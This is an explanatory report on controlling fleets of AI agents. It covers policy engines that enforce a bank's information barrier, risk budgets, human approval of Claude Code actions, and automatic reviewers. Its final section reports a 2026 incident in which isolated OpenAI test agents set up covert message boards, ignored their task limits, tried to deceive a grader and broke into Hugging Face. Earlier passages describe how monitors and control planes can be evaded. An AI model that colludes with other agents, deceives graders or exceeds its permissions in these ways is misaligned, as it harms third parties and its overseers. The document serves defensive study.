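A shared balance can keep fifty agents within a spending limit, but some rules depend on what agents have read. A bank that advises a company on a merger must keep the news from its own traders until the deal is public, because trading on it could be insider dealing. Banks call this separation between advisers and traders an information barrier.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent on each side of the barrier. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal, as its job requires, and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent then holds that information together with the restricted data. The request can also leak information. If the advisory agent asks how easily the market could absorb a large purchase of one company's shares, the trading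 side learns from the question which company to watch. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, and neither trace looks wrong by itself.

### The four inputs of a policy function

The policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues propose runs outside the agents and treats each of the organisation's rules as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

A is the agent, with the owner, purpose and risk class from its registration. P is its path, the steps it has taken so far in the task. s* is the proposed action, including its input, such as the text of a message. Σ is the engine's fleet-wide record of which agents have accessed which kinds of data and which have delegated work to others. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

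The barrier rule returns 1 if the shared record shows that the agent has accessed data from one side and the proposed action involves the other side, and 0 otherwise. When the advisory agent opens the deal file, the engine adds a "deal" tag to that agent's entry. If the advisory agent then tries to delegate to the trading agent, the rule returns 1 and the engine blocks the delegation.

Other controls use fewer of the four inputs:

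| Control | Agent | Steps so far | Proposed action | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | no check | no check | no check | no check |
| Access permissions | yes | no | type only | no |
| Check on a single agent | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Policy engine | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A prompt can tell the advisory agent not to share deal data, but nothing checks whether the agent obeys. The bank could use access permissions to block the advisory agent from ever contacting the trading agent, but that would also block harmless requests made before the advisory agent had read anything confidential.

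*Tether* (2026), which presents another policy engine, gives an example of why the earlier steps matter. The engine allows an agent to upload a status report to an outside website. The agent then copies the company's confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command. The engine blocks it because the file is now labeled sensitive. The label would also follow the inventory through any temporary files the agent used.

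A check on a single agent might be enough in the simplest version of the bank example. The advisory agent's own steps show that it read the deal file, so the check only has to identify which side the trading agent is on. The check fails when another agent is in between. If the advisory agent asks a research agent for a summary, and the research agent later writes to the trading side, the research agent's steps show only a message from the advisory agent. The engine needs the shared record to connect that message to the deal.

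### The score and the fleet's risk budget

Several rules may apply to one action. The engine combines their results into a score, v, for the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all the rules are multiplied together. Suppose a message has a 0.2 probability of violating one rule and a 0.1 probability of violating another. The probability that it violates neither is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so v is 0.28.

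This is correct only if the two violations are independent. If the message can break the second rule only when it also breaks the first, the true probability is 0.2. If it can never break both, the probability is 0.3. With two rules the error is small, but it grows with the number of rules. Fifty rules that each return 0.02 give a score of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. If all fifty respond to the same feature of the message, the true probability could be as low as 0.02. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores might together block an action that no single rule would block.

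For the fleet, the organisation tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget, B. It adds up the final score of every task and requires the expected total to be at most B. A budget of 0.1 means that, on average, it tolerates a tenth of a rule-breaking task at any moment. The more tasks run at once, the less risk each one may carry:

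| Tasks running at once | Average score allowed per task |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 30,000 | 0.0000033 |

Thirty thousand is roughly the number of agents on Anthropic's internal platform, and each would be allowed one violation in about 300,000 tasks.

Because the budget applies "at any moment", it allows more violations than it seems to. If 1,000 tasks run at once and each lasts an hour, the fleet completes 24,000 a day, and an average of 0.0001 violations per task gives 2.4 expected violations a day. With six-minute tasks, the expected number would be 24. A risk officer who wants a daily or yearly limit has to convert the budget first.

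The final score can also miss a leak, because Kaptein and colleagues define it as the score at the last step of the task. Their example rule on sensitive data returns a positive number only when the proposed action sends something outside the company. If an agent e-mails a confidential file and then finishes by writing an internal note, its last step scores zero under that rule, and the leak never counts against the budget. Combining the scores of all the steps would fix this, but a 100-step task with an allowance of 0.0001 could then average only about 0.000001 per step.

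### Where the probabilities come from

The same rule shows how far the scores are from real probabilities. It divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the highest level on the scale. On a five-point scale, an agent that has read only level 1 data and sends an e-mail outside the company scores 0.2. That is twice the whole fleet's budget, though the message may be routine. Kyvvu, the company of two of the paper's authors, is developing an engine in which the scores indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has yet compared these scores with actual violation rates.

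Doing so requires past tasks in which someone has marked every violation. Even if a bank found no violations in a random sample, it would need about 30,000 tasks to be 95% confident that the violation rate was below 0.0001. Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, which is often partly a legal question.

Two papers calibrate thresholds with less data. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each type of field in a tool call, using runs with labelled violations. This keeps the expected rate of missed violations within a chosen limit, but only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. A new kind of deal or a determined attacker could break that condition. *DreamGuard* (2026) combines several risk signals with a weighted formula much like the one for v, and sets its thresholds using only safe runs. Safe runs can show how often it raises false alarms,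 but not how many violations it misses.

Most organisational rules avoid the problem because they test a yes-or-no condition, such as whether an agent that has read deal data is writing to the trading side. The bank can enforce such a rule without estimating any probability. But if every rule returns 0 or 1, and the engine blocks every action that scores 1, the expected total is always zero and the risk budget has no effect.

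### Registration and the check before each action

The engine first applies the rules that depend only on the agent, such as those that require complete registration details and limit its working hours. It also checks the hash of the agent's definition, so the task doesn't start if someone has changed a word of the prompt or added a tool since registration.

The hash matters most for agents that can write code, because they may be able to change themselves. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending e-mail and so bypasses the e-mail tool that the company monitors. If that function becomes part of the agent's definition, the next hash check will reveal it. But the check happens at the start of a task, so the agent can use the function until its next task begins. The hash wouldn't change if the agent saved a function outside its definition,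 if its memory gained a new entry, or if a vendor updated a model without renaming it.

The engine checks the remaining rules before each action. For each task, it keeps a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether someone has given approval. It updates these after every step instead of rereading the whole path, so checking step 1,000 takes no longer than checking step 10. The engine then allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses the task. During a pause, it can add a hint to the agent's instructions or ask a person to decide. In the bank, a hint might tell the advisory agent to get its market data from a public source.

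Rule changes take effect for every agent immediately, like changes to a shared prompt. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend first recording a new rule's decisions without enforcing them, and turning on enforcement only after checking the results.

### Reviewing the logs instead

A bank could also let agents act freely and apply the same rules to their logs afterwards, but the trading agent may already have bought shares by the time anyone finds a breach. Kaptein and colleagues treat log review as the fallback for organisations that cannot intercept an agent's actions.

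An information barrier also requires better logs than most organisations keep. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) discusses almost the same case, with one agent that can read a deal room and another that can message a trading desk. An ordinary log might show that the first agent opened a document at 10:02 and the second sent a message at 10:15, both with permission, but not whether the message contained anything from the document. To show that, the log has to label the two sides of the barrier and record which sources each message drew on. Janssen plans to test this by giving three groups of experts different kinds of logs, but has not yet reported results. Even a detailed log will miss the connection if an agent's summary omits the link to its source, or if a person copies information from one screen to another.

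Reviewers have a complete record, while a check before the action has to rely on whatever has arrived. *Kairos* (2026) offers a compromise in which the engine can release, refuse or hold an action, and has to decide only before the effect becomes irreversible. The bank could hold the advisory agent's request for a few seconds until the shared record was up to date. The bank can't make a human trader forget a deal they have read about, but it may be able to end an agent's session and delete what the agent read, as long as the agent hasn't yet traded or passed the information on.

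### Delay and error rates in working systems

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but other researchers built and tested similar engines in 2026. The closest is FORGE. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to track dependencies across several agents. FORGE links every message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an agent acts, FORGE follows these links back and applies the rules to everything it finds. For example, a rule can block an e-mail to an outsider if the e-mail depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential one.

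The checks add little delay. With 32 agents working at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agents' software. When the researchers replayed recorded requests, FORGE handled about 24,000 a second, roughly 60 times the average rate at which Anthropic screened its agents' actions in August. The record of past events stayed fixed in that test, so FORGE would probably handle fewer requests a second in a busy fleet. *Faramesh* (2026), which tested another engine, found that the delay depends on the rules and the size of the request, not on the size of the agent's model.

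One test used a system of five agents that looks for evidence of drugs' side effects in a US government database. Its rules require each agent to get a supervising agent's approval before making a request. In 15 runs, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. FORGE lengthened the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

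The loss from blocked work can be much greater. On AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, FORGE reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under stricter rules that refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material, it completed only 33.2% of them. A barrier that stopped the advisory agent from doing anything important after reading a deal file would probably be just as frustrating. Enforcement doesn't always reduce output, though. In simulated airline customer service, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the agents received an explanation when FORGE blocked them and often corrected their mistake.

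*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a simpler approach that forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. To simulate an agent under an attacker's full control, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Without these restrictions, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. With them, it never succeeded. In separate tests of ordinary work, the restrictions lowered the agent's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve doubtful actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

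These guarantees depend on the list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one combination, the success rate of data theft in another benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. The engine also keeps a separate record for each session, so it could stop the advisory agent from delegating to the trading agent within one session. But it could not stop a leak in which one session saves deal data to a shared file and another reads it the next day.

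Neither engine calculates expected violations across a fleet or compares them with a budget. The experiments support checking actions against earlier steps, but they don't test the fleet-level objective.

### When the shared record is late or wrong

Kyvvu's engine updates its shared record with a short delay, so parts of the system may briefly use an old version. Kaptein and colleagues accept that the engine could miss violations when many agents act at once. Suppose the research agent receives a summary of the deal and, almost at the same moment, answers a question from the trading agent. If the engine checks the answer before the "deal" tag reaches the record, it lets the answer through. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this problem stale authorization. It can also affect actions that wait for a person's approval, because an agent may read something confidential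 between the approval and the action. The engine then has to check the action again before releasing it.

FORGE holds each check until the record includes everything the action depends on, so that it doesn't act on an old record. An agent therefore has to wait if part of the record is slow or unreachable. The wait is worthwhile for an information barrier, because a late answer to the trading agent does far less harm than a leak.

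Waiting doesn't help if the record is wrong. An employee may save a deal memo in a folder without a restricted label, or an agent may give a false account of its work. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), an authorisation layer stopped agents from interfering directly with one another's tasks, but an agent could still harm another by misreporting the state of its own task. The engine should therefore build the record from the tool calls it intercepts, and never accept an agent's claim that a summary is free of deal data.

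Labelling too much is also a problem. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that when an agent delegates a task, the answer should come back with any barrier tags from that task. If every agent that exchanges a message with the advisory agent gets a "deal" tag and passes it on, soon hardly any agent will be able to contact the trading side. The bank could clear a tag by restarting the agent with an empty context, but it would also have to clear any memory the agent shares with others. Palumbo and colleagues found that shared memory in OpenClaw, the program for running agents, created such a hidden channel.

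### Agents from outside vendors

A bank can check what an outside vendor's agent is about to do only if the vendor allows it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, has allowed such checks since September 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). Before the agent uses a tool, it sends the planned action and the chat history to a checking system the customer chooses. Microsoft says that if this system doesn't answer within one second, the agent proceeds as if the action had been approved.

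One second is enough for a rule engine that needs less than a millisecond, but perhaps not for a language model acting as a judge or for an overloaded service. If an agent fleet makes 100,000 tool calls a day and one check in 1,000 is late, 100 actions go ahead unchecked. An attacker could cause more by slowing the checking system down. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the action the only acceptable response when a check doesn't return in time and the law requires control. Customers may now be able to choose this, since the security company Pangea writes in its documentation that Copilot Studio allows or blocks the action according to the customer's setting. Pangea's checker doesn't scan what tools return, so it could examine a request for a document but not the confidential text that came back.

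Even when a vendor provides only logs, or nothing, the bank can still control access to its own data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places an access check between the agent's tools and the data source. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and an agent's builder can only narrow that limit. If the check used a shared record of what each agent had read, the bank could let a vendor's agent read deal data or trading data, but refuse it trading data once it had read deal data. The bank could not detect two agents exchanging the same information on the vendor's servers.

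### The control plane as a target

An attacker who takes over one agent gets that agent's permissions, but one who takes over the control plane can approve actions for every agent and remove the barrier tags from the shared record. The audit trail is also valuable to an attacker because it may contain the deal data that the barrier protects. Kaptein and colleagues suggest restricting access to the content of each step more tightly than access to the record of the engine's decisions.

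The published designs mostly leave this problem out. Muruaga's threat model excludes attacks on the policy engine. So does *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. As a partial safeguard, the design places some rules in Kubernetes itself, so an agent that steals a credential and bypasses the gateway still can't delete a running program, for instance. The bank's deal database could similarly refuse all requests from trading agents, whatever the policy engine decides. The attacker would then have to break into both the policy engine and the database.

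The bank can also make tampering easier to detect. In Muruaga's log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break the chain, so the bank has to store the latest hash somewhere else to detect it.

The control plane can fail without an attack. If it is down 0.1% of the time, about 43 minutes a month, a bank that blocks unchecked actions will have its whole fleet idle for that time. If the bank lets the agents continue instead, a fleet as busy as Anthropic's would take about a million unchecked actions a month.

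An attacker might do the most damage just by switching the barrier rule from enforcement to recording. The rule would stay in place and the log would fill up as usual, but the engine would no longer block anything. A separate program could test for this by regularly sending a harmless request that the barrier should refuse, and alerting the security team if it gets through.

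## Human approval of agent actions in Claude Code

When a policy engine pauses a task to ask for a person's approval, the pause only helps if the person thinks about the answer. Claude Code provides some of the best public evidence on whether people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

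### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post gives the number of requests behind its figure. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but that may be because they prefer a different approach.

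In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience, using data from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops.

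Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. It acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users who reached 750 sessions by mid-February were unusually heavy users, averaging about five a day. Users also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000, they stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

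None of these figures distinguishes users who studied a command before approving it from users who approved it without reading it. The figures also come from a single product, used mostly for programming, where people can test an agent's work before relying on it.

### A planted dangerous command

To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though approving it had no effect.

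The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which software reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Developers might be more careful with their own code than the testers, who had nothing to lose. But to match auto mode, developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it was testing its own product.

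### Fifty hours of review every hour

Suppose 1,000 agents each make six approval requests an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Each hour's 6,000 requests take 50 hours to review, so the company needs 50 people reviewing without a break. If the fleet runs day and night, it needs 150 eight-hour reviewing shifts a day.

At $60 an hour per reviewer, this costs $3,000 an hour, or $3 per agent-hour. The nine-agent research demonstration spent about $22 per agent-hour on computing, so cost alone might not rule out human review. Keeping reviewers attentive is the harder problem. Each reviewer would see 120 requests an hour and reach 50 after 25 minutes. Beyond 50 requests, Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20.

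The CASE framework, by Telukunta and colleagues, treats this as a capacity problem. Human capacity, multiplied by the help people get from software, must at least match the variety of agent behaviour they supervise. In a rough version that counts only requests, five reviewers can handle 600 an hour, so software would have to settle nine out of every ten requests.

The framework requires enough review capacity for peak demand, not just average demand. If a price alert makes all 1,000 agents ask for approval at once, five reviewers will need 100 minutes to clear the queue. The reviewers will be under the most pressure to approve quickly when all the agents are doing the same thing.

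Telukunta and colleagues also want companies to count manual oversight as "toil", a term from software operations for repetitive manual work, and to set targets for reducing it. This makes the workload visible and gives the company a reason to pay for better filtering. But reviewers could meet the target by reading less, so the company also has to measure the quality of their decisions, as the framework recommends.

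### Pull requests at twice the old rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review when output doubled at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

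| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, though the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a more cautious 1.46 times. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Before the change, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 in a period of the same length afterward, and about 99 of those had no human review.

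The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share not merged went from 9% to 15%. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that human review was unnecessary. Counting reversals misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain, and people who examine less code may find fewer problems to reverse. Some reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the code carefully.

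The company was unusually favourable to AI, and developers were not randomly assigned to use it. The comparison with agent fleets is also imperfect because engineers can usually reverse a code change, but a payment may be final.

Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume pushes developers towards AI review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line as output grew, and far fewer on code from automated fleet accounts. The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people can't, development of that work would stop until they can. Such an audit would test understanding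 directly, unlike a count of approvals.

### Asking only about consequential actions

The CASE framework sorts actions into classes by risk and makes an agent wait for a person's approval only when the consequences could be serious. How many approvals this avoids depends on which actions the company classes as serious. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of about a million tool calls from its customers' software appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. In Mohammadi's benchmark records, 22% of tool calls had lasting effects.

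| Requests that go to a person | Number per hour | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 50 hours |
| 22% | 1,320 | 11 hours |
| 0.8% | 48 | 24 minutes |

The share is probably higher among approval requests than among all tool calls, because agents usually don't ask before harmless steps such as reading a file. The software must also recognise which actions are consequential. A rule based on the department's $30,000 limit would have let the $28,800 air filter order through without asking anyone.

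*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes also asking a person when the agent's confidence is low, and reducing supervision in stages as the agent proves reliable. Its only example is illustrative. As with canary tests, an agent that completes 3,000 actions without a fault could still have a fault rate of one in 1,000, which would mean six faults an hour in this fleet. The agent's record also becomes less relevant when its prompt or model changes.

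### Batches and plans

A reviewer could approve fifty purchases as a single list. If each cost $15,000, the list would show the $750,000 total, which the reviewer would not see in separate requests. But one bad order is easy to miss among fifty, and urgent orders have to wait until the list is ready.

A user who approves a plan approves many actions at once, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But the user approves the plan before the agent has chosen every action, so if a tool fails and the agent finds another way to reach its goal, the user may never have agreed to the new method.

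### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders the actions that the first one blocked.

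In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At 6,000 requests an hour, that is about 24 wrong blocks an hour. When blocked, the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, it might let Claude overwrite the project's history because the user had asked it to "clean up the PR". If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the fleet would produce six dangerous requests an hour. The reviewer would let through about one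 of them, while people as inattentive as the paid testers would let through five.

Tests with deliberate attacks gave similar results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have had different users and tasks.

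In a fleet, an automatic reviewer has the same weakness as a shared prompt, because wording that misleads it once can mislead it for every agent. The orchestrator's instruction to a subagent also looks to the reviewer like a request from the user, so an unauthorised task can seem approved. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, and checks the subagent's actions again before the subagent returns its results.

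### Supervision by the owning team and intervention

Telukunta and colleagues recommend that each team supervise its own agents within limits set by the company. A purchasing team is more likely than a central reviewer to notice that an order makes no sense. But this spreads the work without reducing it. If a team has twenty agents that each make six requests an hour, reviewing them still takes one person's full attention, and fifty such teams need fifty people. A team also can't see that other teams' agents are writing to the same customer, and it may be too willing to approve orders it wants filled.

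People can also let agents act without approving each step, and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and warns that requiring approval for every action may create friction without making anyone safer. Intervening afterward works for a developer who watches one agent and can undo its changes, but it would not have saved the 200 computing jobs that an Anthropic agent deleted in 90 seconds. Someone responsible for 1,000 agents needs alarms that show which ones need attention, and the authority to stop them.

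People also seem to be less involved when tasks are harder. In the data from Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but the agents in the air filter example detected none about the price.

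### The case for keeping approval

A person may know something that no rule covers. Suppose the invoice agent asks to renew the document-signing service, but a manager knows that the company will switch to another one next month. An automatic reviewer can't take that into account unless someone has written it down.

Anthropic's experiment couldn't test this advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so their review added very little. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully.

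Irreversible actions may also be rare enough for people to review properly. At 48 an hour, a company with four reviewers on duty could spend five minutes on each request, and each reviewer would see 12 an hour instead of 120. Anthropic's fleet would need a narrower rule, because 0.8% of a billion checks a month is eight million, which would take about 67,000 hours to review even at 30 seconds each.

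The company can repeat Anthropic's experiment to check whether its reviewers are attentive. It would occasionally replace a request's text with a dangerous action that the system cannot carry out, and count how many of these the reviewers refuse. If they refused only 14 in 100, as the paid testers did, the company would be paying four people on every shift for very little protection.

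## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Reviewers can investigate a warning and still misjudge it. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI traced a security alert to agents the company was testing and advised that there was no need to stop them. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another, but about 700 of them took part in the attack.

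Most of the evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A test with the safeguards off

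The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it in parallel. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. But agents sometimes need to install software, so they could all reach one internal server that supplied it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also lacked the system prompt and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often commercial agents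 would behave this way.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in July to the idea that the AI had gone rogue. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), he points out that people chose to switch off the safeguards, and says the system followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, but his claim about the instructions fits badly with what Wijk and colleagues found a month later. The agents were told that they could each use only one specified weakness in their target program and that any other approach would fail the task, but hundreds of them ignored this.

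### How isolated agents began to communicate

On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the shared software server asking any other agent to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this, and they eventually turned the server into a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for installing software, which also let them leave messages. An access check would have shown only permitted use, and probably couldn't have distinguished one agent from another.

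OpenAI's explanation is that it trains its models to collaborate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and the training rewarded them for it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

About 1,200 agents used the board that appeared in July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board.

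The agents soon had a coordinator. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. While active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. It acted like an orchestrator but recruited agents that were already running instead of starting its own, so an ordinary trace would have no parent link between it and the agents working for it.

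Budgets did little to contain the group. Each agent had a limit on its own run, but the handover allowed the project to outlast its founder's budget. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to try risky experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the group something.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

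These tasks were a shared trigger, like the price alert that reached fifty purchasing agents. If 20,000 agents had divided the tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have been working on a task that no model had ever solved. They had the same problem at the same time and could reach the same server. The research model rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

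The unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. The share of unsolved tasks is smaller, perhaps because agents found other ways to solve some of the tasks involving those programs.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

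The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible. This difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers wouldn't have deterred agents that already had them, but an accepted way to report a task as impossible might have.

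OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of these conditions seems very unusual for a company's fleet. A purchasing agent might have to find a discontinued part, with a budget for days of searching and a shared folder of other agents' notes. Those agents would have stronger safeguards and no hacking assignment, so a break-in is much less likely, but they could easily start using the folder to coordinate in ways nobody planned. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

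### From one discovery to 700 attackers

On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board, and early the next morning it found a first way into the company's systems. About 20% of the agents active on the board were then taking part in the attack. Soon more than 90% of the 533 agents active by then were taking part, as others dropped other projects to join.

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that they did much of this within 13 hours. A daily review of the traces could have missed most of the attack until it was over.

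In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIはなぜHugging Faceを侵害したのか、詳細な調査結果を公表* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission. When another agent with no authority over anyone urged it to continue, it treated the urging as permission.

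### Ten weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an internal team notices the board and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
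| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt server, which erases the board |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents create new boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An identity alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
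| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face 69 days after the first message, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

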